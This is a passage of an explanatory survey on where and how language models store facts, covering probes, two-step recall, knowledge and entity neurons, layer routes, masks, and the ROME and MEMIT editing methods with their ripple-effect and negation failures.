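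Faithfulness can overstate how well these formulas work because it counts only the first token of an answer. The formula for "attended the university" scored well partly because the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people. Rohweder and colleagues also chose the best layer and $\beta$ using the same subjects they report scores for. And because a formula only has to match the model's own answer, it can score highly even when that answer is false.

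Ravfogel and colleagues avoided some of these problems by training linear probes on a large set of facts the models had recalled correctly, then testing the probes on new subjects. In three models with 1 to 14 billion weights, the probes picked the first token of the right answer from the whole vocabulary 53% to 55% of the time. Always choosing the most common answer for each relation would have scored 14% to 18%. The probes worked best on layers about three quarters of the way through each model. As with other probes, these results don't show that the models themselves extract the attributes this way.

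### Chains of two facts

This account predicts that a model may have trouble with questions that require two facts. To complete "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" without writing out intermediate steps, a model has to recall that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin. It can look up Texas as an attribute of Dallas in the early and middle layers. But by the time it has extracted "Texas", it may already be past the layers that could look up the capital.

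Studies of such two-step questions partly support this. Sohee Yang and colleagues (2024) found substantial evidence that models work out the middle item internally, but weaker evidence that they then use it to find the answer. *Hopping Too Late* (Eden Biran and colleagues, 2024) found that moving a hidden state from a later layer back to an earlier one corrected many wrong answers, because the second lookup could then take place. Dai and colleagues got a similar result when they used a similar method on facts taught by fine-tuning. However, Ravfogel and colleagues note in summarising this work that a model may also go directly from the question to the correct answer without representing the middle item.

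Their theory shows why chains are hard for a model to answer at once. The model must either make the whole table of facts available again in a different layer for each step, or store the result of every possible chain with each subject. With 10 relations, a subject needs 10 attributes for single facts, 100 for chains of two and 1,000 for chains of three. A model that writes down each intermediate answer doesn't have to do either. The written word "Texas" re-enters at the first layer as a new token, and the model can look up its capital like any other fact. In their construction, a single layer is then enough for a chain of any length.

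The Dallas question comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They built a substitute for the model's MLPs out of units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons, and traced how features influenced one another on a given prompt. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the answer "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento".

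This is good evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step, since a direct link from Dallas to Austin would not have produced Sacramento. The tracing also showed such a link, so the model seems to have used both routes at once, much as the heads in Pythia combine several partial answers.

The method leaves much unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues report that it gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of the computation. The substitute reproduces the MLPs imperfectly, and the analysis includes the remaining errors without interpreting them. The method also takes the original model's attention patterns as given, so it can trace what a head copies from "Dallas" but not why the head attends to "Dallas".

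## Whether a fact has a place in the weights

Lindsey and colleagues could switch off the idea of Texas inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, but this did not show which weights hold the fact that Dallas is in Texas. In a database, an administrator could point to the row that holds that fact. Since about 2021, researchers have tried to find similar locations for facts in language models, first by looking for the few neurons responsible for a fact and more recently by looking for neurons, layers or sets of weights that pass stricter tests.

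### What would count as finding a fact

Suppose someone proposes that a certain set of neurons holds the fact (France, capital-of, Paris). Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, set out three conditions for such a claim:

- Necessary: when they remove the set, the model no longer answers "Paris".
- Sufficient: when the prompt contains a meaningless placeholder instead of "France", copying in the set's activations from a normal run brings "Paris" back.
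- Specific: neither step has much effect on anything else, such as the capital of Italy.

Each of these criteria is easy to meet alone. The final layer is necessary for every fact, the whole model is sufficient for every fact it can recall, and removing a neuron that does nothing is harmless. A convincing location for a fact has to meet all three, and it should do so however the question is worded, because the fact stays the same.

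Testing for these three conditions can still give the wrong answer. If a model stores a fact twice, removing either copy changes nothing, so neither copy counts as necessary. A part can also meet all three conditions without containing the fact. For example, a library's only catalogue card for a book doesn't contain the book's text, but it is necessary because nobody can find the book without it, sufficient because a reader who has forgotten the title can use it to fetch the book, and specific because removing it leaves every other book as easy to find as before.

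### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched the 36,864 MLP neurons of BERT-base, a 12-layer model. They scored each neuron $i$ by its contribution to the right answer:

$$\mathrm{Attr}(i) = \bar w_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\alpha \bar w_i)}{\partial w_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $\bar w_i$ is the neuron's normal activation on the prompt, and $P(w)$ is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is $w$. The integral adds up the changes in that probability as the activation rises from zero to its normal level. The score therefore equals $P(\bar w_i) - P(0)$, which is how much the probability would fall if the activation were set to zero.

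They computed the scores for about nine wordings of each fact. For each wording, they kept the neurons with at least a fifth of the highest score. They then kept only the neurons that most of the wordings shared, which left about four per fact. Silencing these neurons lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% of its value on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Silencing a similar number of neurons chosen for their high activation lowered the probability by 1.5%.

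Silencing the neurons was partly bound to lower the answer's probability, because the method picks neurons that have this effect. A test on web text is more informative. The neurons for Dublin responded strongly to sentences that call it Ireland's capital and weakly to one that calls it the country's most iconic destination. But a 29% drop would lower an answer's probability from 0.80 to 0.57, and the model would still give that answer. Two facts with the same relation also shared more than one of their four neurons, so some of these neurons probably respond to "capital of" rather than to Dublin.

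In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) used the same method on grammar. They looked for the neurons that make BERT choose "these" or "those" before a plural noun and "this" or "that" before a singular one, and found one neuron for each case. Silencing the plural neuron also made BERT less likely to produce "both" and "several", which the search had not included. It had the same effect on "scattered", which is not a plural form but usually comes before plural nouns. Yet silencing these neurons changed at most 5.2% of BERT's choices. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite tests in which the method changed the model's answer in 1.7% to 47.9% of cases, depending on the model and the dataset.

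They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge. The grammar result alone doesn't support that, because a method that finds neurons for both facts and grammar may find them for anything that MLPs help to compute. The small effects are a better objection, because they suggest that the model doesn't depend on these few neurons to produce either a plural or the name of a capital city.

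A further problem is that Dai, Dong and colleagues kept only the neurons that most wordings shared, so their procedure could not reveal how many differed. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, measured this with the ParaRel paraphrases:

$$\text{consistency} = \frac{\text{neurons found for more than one wording}}{\text{neurons found for at least one wording}}$$

By all three search methods, 77% of facts in Llama 3 8B fell below the cut-off for consistency, compared with 42% in the much smaller GPT-2. The cut-off is a matter of choice, but even for the Llama 3 facts above it, fewer than a fifth of the neurons were found for more than one wording.

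They then set the weights of the neurons found for one wording to zero. For the inconsistent facts in Llama 3, this scored 0.34 at erasing the answer to that wording, where 1 is complete success, and 0.04 at erasing the answer to other wordings. Noise in the search can't be the whole explanation, because zeroing irrelevant neurons would have failed on the original wording too. Zeroing every neuron found for any wording raised the score on other wordings to 0.40, but more than doubled the model's perplexity on ordinary text. Knowledge neurons depend on wording much as the truth probes of Haller and colleagues did.

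### An attempt to decode a lookup neuron by neuron

In 2023 a team at Google DeepMind tried to work out exactly how a model looks up a simple kind of fact, whether an athlete plays baseball, basketball or American football. They reduced the relevant part of Pythia-2.8B to five MLP layers that receive a first name and a surname. On a filtered set of athletes, these five layers still gave the right sport 86% of the time.

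The layers can do this only if something in them responds to the combination of first name and surname. Adding up separate evidence from each name would not be enough. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball. If each name contributed a score, the imaginary Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan would have the same combined total as the two real players, so at least one of them would be classed as a basketball player too.

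In the simplest arrangement, some neurons would each detect one person's combination of names and add everything the model knows about that person. Experiments counted against this. Cutting the connections between the MLP layers hurt performance, so the layers build on one another's results. The team also disabled neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. Different facts generally depended on different neurons, though there was some overlap between the year the NBA drafted him and the year he played in the Olympics.

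The third experiment measured how strongly a neuron responds to a combination of names, with $E$ standing for its activation:

$$E(\text{Michael Jordan}) - E(\text{Michael Smith}) - E(\text{Keith Jordan}) + E(\text{Keith Smith})$$

The result is zero for a neuron that only adds up evidence from each name and positive for one that detects the pair. In the typical neuron that directly influences the answer, the non-linear step supplied about 23% of the result. The rest was already in the neuron's input, because earlier neurons had begun to combine the names.

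The team also considered a two-stage lookup, in which the first layers turn each name into an arbitrary code and later layers match the code to a sport. A probe should then fail to read the sport in the first stage and suddenly succeed in the second, but its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step near the end.

One neuron did have a recognisable role, separating baseball players from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89. Disabling it raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the typical probability of the right answer fell from 85% to 75%. But the neuron serves hundreds of players, and it also responded to the word "External" in the "External links" heading of Wikipedia articles. The researchers judged that they had mostly failed in their main aim. One kind of fact in one small model can't settle the matter, though there is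 little reason to expect training on arbitrary pairs of names and sports to arrange neurons in a way that people can follow.

### Single neurons for people and places

Many researchers turned from neurons to sparse autoencoders, separate networks trained to split a model's internal states into interpretable units. Interest in neurons has since revived. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that describing a model's computation takes about as few MLP neurons as sparse autoencoder units.

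Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that stand for a person or place, whatever the question about it. The title alludes to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. They took 200 popular entities from PopQA, such as Barack Obama, Paris and *Toy Story*, and searched Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B as follows:

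1. Give the model short prompts about one entity, such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump".
2. Record the activation of every MLP neuron at the last token of the name. Rescale it by that neuron's average and spread on 399 unrelated prompts, and call the result $z$.
3. Score each neuron by $\mathrm{mean}(z)^2 / \mathrm{sd}(z)$, which favours neurons that respond strongly and to the same degree whatever the prompt asks.
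4. Take the neuron with the highest score as the candidate "entity cell".

For 99% of the entities, the winning neuron was in the first six of the model's 28 layers. To test whether recall depends on this neuron, Yona and colleagues multiplied its activation by a factor lowered in steps from 1 to −3. Applying a factor of −3 to the Obama neuron cut a measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while the same measure for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this test.

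To test whether activating the neuron they had found was enough to produce the answer, they replaced the name in a question with X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the hidden state at X to an average over many entities and then activated the neuron. A trial succeeded if the first token of a correct answer was among the model's five most probable next tokens. Activating the right neuron succeeded on 63.3% of the 109 questions that the model could answer with the name in place, compared with 1.8% for the average state alone and 1.8% for activating another entity's neuron.

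The same neuron usually ranked first for misspellings of Obama's name, for both "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" in other scripts. Further training to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. These neurons are much more stable than the knowledge neurons of Chen and colleagues, as one would expect if they identify a subject by more than its spelling.

Other model families gave weaker results:

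| Model | Neurons that passed suppression, of 200 | Of those, activation restored facts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In these four other families, the top neuron stayed the same in only 30% to 50% of attempts when the form of a name changed. Qwen3-8B, a later model from the same family as Qwen2.5, also had candidate neurons in its early layers, but the causal evidence was weaker. In OLMo, suppressing one entity's neuron also damaged recall of facts about the control entity.

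The tests are also more lenient than they sound. Multiplying an activation by −3 makes the neuron push the hidden state the opposite way, three times as hard, which could make a model fail even if it would have coped with the neuron's removal. In the activation test, Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and they note that this may make the results look better than they are. They also used only two prompts per entity, so a neuron could look consistent partly by luck.

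Another reason for caution is that some of the neurons on their list may respond to a word rather than to the thing it names. Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Troy and Helen of Troy, and Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid. In each pair, both names end with the same word, and the search reads the last token of the name. Many of the films on the list have ordinary words as titles, such as *Cars*, *Frozen* and *Up*, and a neuron for the word would be hard to tell from a neuron for the film. The results for misspellings and other scripts are evidence against this explanation for Obama and Paris.

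Most subjects can't have a neuron of their own, because the first six layers of Qwen2.5-7B contain about 114,000 neurons and English Wikipedia has about seven million articles. Even if entity cells exist for famous people, the model must recognise everyone else some other way.

### Several layers and more than one route

The causal tracing of Meng and colleagues had pointed to the middle MLPs, at the last token of the subject, as the place where models look facts up. Hochman and colleagues asked which layers have to process the subject for the answer to come out right. They tested 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure was:

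1. Take the hidden state at "Angela Merkel" from one layer and copy it into all higher layers, so that it no longer changes. Find the lowest layer at which the model still answers "German".
2. Start again from the name's initial vector and jump as far up the stack as possible, feeding the vector directly into a higher layer. Give the skipped layers the states from a prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English.
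3. If the answer is still "German", the skipped layers were not needed. Continue from the layer just reached and jump again, until the state needs no more processing.
4. To look for another route, repeat steps 2 and 3 without stopping at the layer found in step 1.

On average, the subject's state needed no more processing after about layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. The shortest routes found this way averaged six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the initial vector. A third of the routes in Llama and nearly four fifths in Qwen skipped at least one layer. So a fact typically needed several layers, which in Llama were usually consecutive.

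The search without an upper limit found a different route for about 80% of the facts in both models. These backup routes were longer and ended much higher, on average around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the facts, the early part of one route worked when joined to the later part of the other.

A model may have a backup route without using it. Hochman and colleagues forced the information through chosen layers, and they say that the backups could be leftovers from training that play no part in a normal run. Their 80% also counts any route that differs from the first, however slightly, although the averages suggest that most differ a great deal. Each layer in Llama 3.1 8B has over 200 million weights, so knowing that a fact needs layers 4 and 8 narrows the search only a little. Some of those layers may not supply the fact, but only put the state into a form that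 another layer can use.

Because of this redundancy, checking whether a component is necessary is a poor test on its own. Chughtai and colleagues had already found that several partly independent contributions add up to an answer, so no single one has to be essential. Hochman and colleagues suggest that redundancy may also explain why the best place to edit a fact is often not the place that tracing identifies.

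### Different weights for different question formats

Elhelo and colleagues changed the format of the question instead of its wording. A model can be tested on the capital of France by having it finish a sentence, fill a gap, answer an open question, choose the answer from a list, identify the wrong item in a list, or judge a statement true or false. If all six formats draw on the same store of facts, a model that learns a fact in one format should also answer correctly in the others, provided it has learned how those formats work.

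They tested this on 105 saved stages of OLMo 3 7B's training, with 230 facts. For a fact $f$ and a format $t$, let $E(f,t)$ be the first stage at which the model reliably retrieves the fact in that format. Let $E(f,\bar t)$ be the first stage at which it does so in any other format, and let $E(\cdot,t)$ be the first stage at which it retrieves at least a quarter of all facts in format $t$. A single store predicts that

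$$E(f,t) \le \max\big(E(f,\bar t),\ E(\cdot,t)\big)$$

Of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test this, 47.9% broke the rule. The figure for a 32-billion-weight model was 50.3%.

The rule could also fail if the model keeps facts in a single store but learns them gradually. Recognising Paris in a list takes less knowledge than producing it, so a weakly stored fact might be enough for one format and not for another. The results lean towards this explanation. Facts that the model could produce appeared on time in other formats, apart from true-or-false questions, in 40% to 90% of cases, compared with only 3% to 42% for facts that it could pick from a list.

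The rule was also hardest to satisfy for sentence completion, where 31.9% of facts appeared on time. The model had to give "Paris" an average probability above 0.6 after phrases like "The capital city of France is", which could just as well continue with "a" or "one of". When Elhelo and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.8, the model never counted as competent at completion. The 47.9% therefore overstates how often separate storage is the only explanation.

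Their second experiment looked at the weights. It builds on *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* (Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues, 2023), which trained a "mask" that marks each weight of a model for keeping or removal. The mask is trained to make the model lose a chosen group of statements while leaving everything else intact and removing as few weights as possible. In GPT-2 models, removing under 2% of the masked layers' weights typically made the model much worse at a dozen or more chosen statements, such as that a café is a restaurant, with almost no effect on others.

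Elhelo and colleagues trained masks over attention heads and MLP neurons, one for each combination of fact and format, and added a reward for sufficiency. They used well-known facts that the models could already retrieve in every format, and tested each mask on wordings that had played no part in its training. For the official languages of countries in OLMo 2 7B, the results were:

| Intervention | Effect |
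|---|---|
| Remove the set, ask about the same fact in the same format | Accuracy fell by 29% to 89%, depending on the format |
| Remove the set, ask about the same fact in another format | Changed by at most 8% |
| Remove the set, ask about other facts in the same format | Changed by at most 8% |
| Blank out the country, restore the set's activations | 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy returned |

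The pattern held for other relations and in models with up to 27 billion weights. The sets of neurons found for different formats of the same fact had little overlap. On average, 5% of the neurons that appeared in either of two sets appeared in both, compared with the 0.4% that would be expected for random sets from the same layers.

Asking the models to think first changed how much accuracy they lost. In Gemma 2 9B, on questions about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own set cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered at once and by 12% to 30% when it thought first. Removing the most damaging set from another format cut accuracy by at most 8% when the model answered at once and by 11% to 31% when it thought first. A model that writes out its reasoning apparently draws on weights that it would otherwise use for other kinds of question. This may partly explain why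 thinking recovers facts in the tests of Calderon and colleagues.

### Why these results can all be true

Yona and colleagues found one neuron that affects every tested fact about Obama, and Elhelo and colleagues found many neurons for a single fact in a single format. These results conflict only if both kinds of neuron are supposed to contain facts. An MLP neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector to the hidden state, so what the Obama neuron adds can differ only in scale between a question about his wife and one about his birthplace. Other parts of the model have to produce the particular answer. The neuron could identify the subject so that later layers can retrieve the requested fact, which is the reading Yona and colleagues favour.

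The layers that Hochman and colleagues identified fit this account fairly well. In Qwen3 8B, the subject usually needed processing up to about layer 8, well above most of the entity neurons. However, they could get the model to reproduce the subject's full name from a state along the main route in only 9% of cases in Qwen and 13% in Llama. This is weak evidence against the account, because a state may identify someone without being in a form that lets the model write out the name. The neuron's vector may also already include some of Obama's attributes, as the subject vectors do in the small models of Ravfogel and colleagues. Someone could check this by activating the neuron and disabling the MLPs above it at the same token. If the model still named Obama's wife, her name must have come from the vector or from attention.

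The masks are harder to interpret, because a search that looks for a set of neurons with certain properties may find one even if the model isn't organised that way. Elhelo and colleagues considered the possibility of one shared store with a separate reading mechanism for each format. Damage to the store should then affect the fact in all formats, and damage to a reading mechanism should affect all facts in that format. Neither happened. But a fact could also depend on several parts that every format uses to different degrees. Suppose that four parts of a model add support for "Paris", and that the model gives this answer when the total is at least 5:

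| Part | Support in an open question | Support in multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 3 |
| D | 1 | 3 |

Without A and B, the model fails the open question, with a total of 2, but succeeds at multiple choice, with a total of 6. Restoring only A and B swaps the totals, and so the results. By all three conditions, then, A and B hold the fact for open questions. By the same reasoning, C and D hold it for multiple choice, even though all four parts contribute to both kinds of question.

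The small overlap between formats doesn't settle the question either. When Bayazit and colleagues repeated their search for the same statements from different random starting points, the masks shared only about 4% of their weights. They searched over individual weights in smaller models, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that two masks for the same knowledge can be almost completely different, and that each may be one of many sets of weights that would work.

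### Telling redundancy from separate storage

Elhelo and colleagues acknowledge that they have not counted how many such sets exist for each fact, and propose a way to find out. An experimenter would find a set for one fact in one format, exclude those neurons, and search again with the same fact and format. If the experimenter kept finding new sets that worked about as well, the fact would be redundantly encoded, and different sets for different formats would not be evidence of separate storage. If the experimenter found no more sets for open questions, while the sets for multiple choice still worked, separate storage would be the better explanation. Training the masks took about five hours of computing per fact on one processor, so the test is feasible for dozens of facts, but locating a fact this way takes far more work than looking up a row in a database.

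A second test could teach a model invented facts only as plain statements, and teach it to handle multiple-choice questions using other facts. If the model could then answer multiple-choice questions about the invented facts, it would have had no opportunity to store them separately for that format. If the search still found a separate set of neurons for multiple choice, those neurons would have to be part of how the model uses the fact, and the same explanation would become likely for Paris.

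## Rewriting a fact to test whether it was found

Switching parts of a model off and on can show that an answer depends on them, but not that they contain the fact. Changing the fact looks like a better test. If someone changes France's capital to "Lyon" in a database, the result of every query that uses that entry changes too, including one for the mayor of the French capital. Likewise, if a model holds a fact in known weights, rewriting those weights should change the fact and everything that follows from it, and leave the rest alone. Knowledge editing means changing a few weights so that a model gives a new answer about one fact.

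The reasoning fails if an edit can produce the new answer without changing the stored fact. Meng and colleagues recognized this problem, writing that "uttering words by rote is different from knowing a fact" because knowledge carries over to new contexts. They meant edits made with their method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to carry over too.

### How ROME changes one fact

ROME edits one of the middle MLPs that causal tracing had pointed to, treating its second matrix, $W$, as a linear associative memory of keys and values. One of Meng and colleagues' edits made GPT-2 XL treat the physicist Pierre Curie as a medical researcher:

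1. Find the key $k_*$. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end in "Pierre Curie", and average the vectors that enter $W$ at the last token of the name.
2. Find the value $v_*$. Search for a vector that, in place of the MLP's output at that token, makes "medicine" as probable as possible after "Pierre Curie's area of work is". The search also penalises changes to what the model predicts after "Pierre Curie is a", to preserve what else it associates with him.
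3. Change $W$ so that it turns $k_*$ into $v_*$ and disturbs the other stored pairs as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution. Let the columns of $K$ be the keys already in the memory and the columns of $V$ their values. ROME assumes that $W$ is the best least-squares fit to these pairs, which means that $WKK^\top = VK^\top$. It then looks for a new matrix $\hat W$ that

$$\text{minimises } \lVert \hat W K - V \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat W k_* = v_*$$

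The standard method for such problems adds an unknown vector $\Lambda$ (a Lagrange multiplier) to enforce the constraint. Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\hat W K K^\top = V K^\top + \Lambda k_*^\top$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^\top$ leaves $(\hat W - W)\,C = \Lambda k_*^\top$. Since $C$ is symmetric, this becomes

$$\hat W = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

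Substituting $\hat W$ into the constraint gives the formula for $\Lambda$. Its numerator is the difference between what the memory should return for Curie and what it returns now. The matrix $C$ describes how the existing keys are spread out. There is no list of those keys, so Meng and colleagues estimated $C$ from a sample of Wikipedia text. The added matrix is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name.

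A small memory for capitals shows what $C$ does. Take the overlapping keys $(1, 0)$ for France and $(0.6, 0.8)$ for Italy, and let the output be scores for Paris, Rome and Lyon. The first matrix below returns Paris for France and Rome for Italy. To make Lyon the capital of France, the formula gives $\Lambda = (-1, 0, 1)$ and $C^{-1}k_* = (1, -0.75)$, which leads to the second matrix:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.75\\ 0 & 1.25\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} \quad\longrightarrow\quad \hat W = \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1.25\\ 1 & -0.75\end{pmatrix}$$

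For France, the new matrix gives Lyon a score of 1 and Paris a score of 0. For Italy, it still gives Rome a score of 1 and the others 0, because $(1, -0.75)$ is at right angles to Italy's key. An update that used France's own key in place of $C^{-1}k_*$ would also have given Lyon a score of 0.6 for Italy. A real layer probably has to handle many more keys than its vectors have dimensions, so ROME can reduce this spillover but not prevent it.

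After the edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie was known for inventing the first vaccine and had worked with the physician Joseph Lister. Neither claim was part of the edit, so the model had carried the change into new contexts, although it did so by making up details. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of 21,919 false statements of this kind, called CounterFact. These are the results for 7,500 edits to GPT-2 XL, made one at a time:

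| Method | New answer beats old, same wording | New answer beats old, other wordings | Similar subjects keep the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100% | 87.9% | 40.4% |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on each change | 99.1% | 48.7% | 70.3% |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

The scores only compare the probabilities of two answers, so a model can pass even when a third answer is more probable than either. Even so, ROME was the only method in the comparison that did well on every measure. When Meng and colleagues tried other tokens and layers, edits generalised best at the last token of the subject in the middle layers, where causal tracing had found its early site. They took this as confirmation that the MLPs in those layers store the facts. A later method from the same group, MEMIT,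 spreads each change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

### Tracing does not predict where an edit will work

The match was between averages over many facts, which can agree even when the results for individual facts do not. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared tracing and editing fact by fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J got right. ROME and MEMIT usually edit this model in layers 4 to 9, but tracing placed many of the facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, editing that fact should work best in the layers where tracing places it.

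Hase and colleagues used ROME on each fact at several different layers, including the first and the last. They scored each edit by how much of the possible gain in the new answer's probability it achieved:

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{edited}}(o^*) - p_{\text{original}}(o^*)}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(o^*)}$$

Here $o^*$ is the new answer. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in the score, and adding the tracing result for that fact and layer raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the layer ROME usually edits in GPT-J, edits were slightly less successful for facts with stronger tracing effects there (a correlation of −0.13).

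This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result also held when Hase and colleagues scored the edits on other wordings and similar subjects, and when they replaced ROME with constrained fine-tuning. They tried other goals too, such as erasing a fact by making the model less likely to answer "Spain" when asked where the Autonomous University of Madrid is. Tracing hardly helped even with erasure, where one would expect location to matter most. Across all the methods and goals, it explained at most 3.2% of the variation beyond what the layer explained.

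Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit to a layer that doesn't hold the fact can still work because it overrides what other layers contribute to the residual stream. For example, if layers 16 to 20 together add 5 to the score for Paris, an edit at layer 6 that adds 10 to the score for Lyon will change the answer without altering those layers.

A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the editor found the original fact. The result doesn't refute causal tracing, which shows where the hidden states carry information about the answer. That may not be where the answer is easiest to change. Hase and colleagues also accept that tracing identified a useful token, since ROME works better on average at the last token of the subject's name than at other tokens.

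### What follows from a fact often stays the same

The argument for editing as a test also predicts that the consequences of a fact will change with it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these changes ripple effects and built a set of 5,000 edits to look for them. One edit gives the musician Prince an extra sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The six tests ask about facts at most two steps away:

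| Test | Question after the edit | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| Logical generalisation | Who are Carminowe's siblings? | Now includes Prince |
| Composition with the new object | What do Prince's siblings do? | Now includes Carminowe's profession |
| Composition with another subject | Who are the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records? | Now includes Carminowe |
| Aliases | Who are the siblings of Prince Roger Nelson? | Now includes Carminowe |
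| Preservation | Is Tyka Nelson still Prince's sibling? | Yes |
| Other relations | Who is Prince's mother? | Unchanged |

Cohen and colleagues tried three editing methods on five models. The methods changed the target fact but did poorly on most of these tests. Larger models did better, and edits to frequently mentioned subjects led to more logical errors. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) notes that edited models did worst on the two kinds of composition, and that on a related benchmark they did worse as questions required more steps.

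Some of these failures have little to do with editing. Questions about Carminowe's siblings are subject to the reversal curse, and models have trouble combining facts even when they learned them in ordinary training. Meng and colleagues report that a ROME edit works in only one direction. Changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" leaves "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" unchanged, so changing both takes two edits. One would expect this one-way effect even if ROME had found exactly the right weights.

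A control in the same study helps to separate the two explanations. Cohen and colleagues also put the new fact in the prompt without changing the weights. This simple method got the best scores, though still far from perfect. The models could evidently work out some consequences of a new fact when they read it, but not when an editing method had written it into the weights.

Related facts can also still lead an edited model to the old fact. In *ThinkEval*, Baser, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2025) used a newer method, AlphaEdit, to change Harry Potter's school in Llama 3 8B from Hogwarts to Ilvermorny. By the usual measure, the edit was a complete success. But they had also collected 100 chains of one to five simple questions that led from Harry to Hogwarts in the original model. For example, one could ask which house he belonged to (Gryffindor) and then which school has that house. After the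 edit, 80 of the 100 chains still led to Hogwarts. Even when asked directly, the model gave the old answer in one of five attempts.

It isn't obvious that all of these chains should have broken. Gryffindor would still be part of Hogwarts if Harry had gone elsewhere, so the edited model ought to change his house, but the edit doesn't specify a new one. The study also found that in Llama 3 8B, the original fact was much harder to recover after a ROME edit than after an AlphaEdit one (0.13 against 0.51, where 1 means as easy as before the edit). But ROME preserved only 69% of the related facts that should have stayed the same, by the study's measure, compared with 89% for AlphaEdit. ROME may have hidden the old fact partly by damaging related ones.

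*ChainEdit* (2025) tries to solve the problem by using logical rules to find related facts and editing them together. This may make an edited model more consistent, but it abandons the original test, which relied on the assumption that changing a fact in the right place would change its consequences without further edits.

### Negated questions

Edited models also fail in a stranger way when a prompt contains the word "not". *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine methods in the same family as ROME on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. One edit changed the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model then produced "English" after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", as intended, but it often did the same after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not".

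Liu and colleagues then turned the edit around, and taught the models that her mother tongue is *not* English. In a third test, they asked a positively edited model to judge the new statement true or false. The table gives the results for MEMIT in Llama 3 8B, after 2,000 edits from each dataset:

| Dataset | Edit "is", ask "is": gives new object | Edit "is", ask "is not": gives new object | Edit "is not", ask "is": gives new object | Edit "is": judges new statement true |
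|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-CounterFact | 98.2% | 69.4% | 81.5% | 64.6% |
| ZsRE | 95.5% | 87.0% | 83.5% | 64.4% |
| Wiki-CounterFact | 77.5% | 6.2% | 43.6% | 60.9% |
| MQuAKE | 96.7% | 60.0% | 79.0% | 32.8% |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a complete collapse of all nine methods on all four datasets. That overstates the result on Wiki-CounterFact, where Llama answered only 4% to 8% of negated questions with the new object after a positive edit. They compare editing to an adversarial attack, in which a tiny, meaningless change to a picture makes a program label a panda as a gibbon. In their view, editing methods find whatever shortcut produces the target word, because nothing in the procedure specifies when that word would be wrong.

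Liu and colleagues don't report how the unedited models did on the prompts in the second column of results, so we can't tell how much of the failure comes from editing. Earlier studies had already found unedited models inconsistent under negation, so the original Llama might complete "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "French". If it did so 69% of the time, the edited fact would be behaving just like a fact the model had learned in training.

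The third column doesn't have this problem. An unedited model that has learned that Darrieux spoke French should not output that her mother tongue is English. Training the model to output that her mother tongue is not English made it output that her mother tongue is English, so the edit had linked "English" to her name largely regardless of the words between them.

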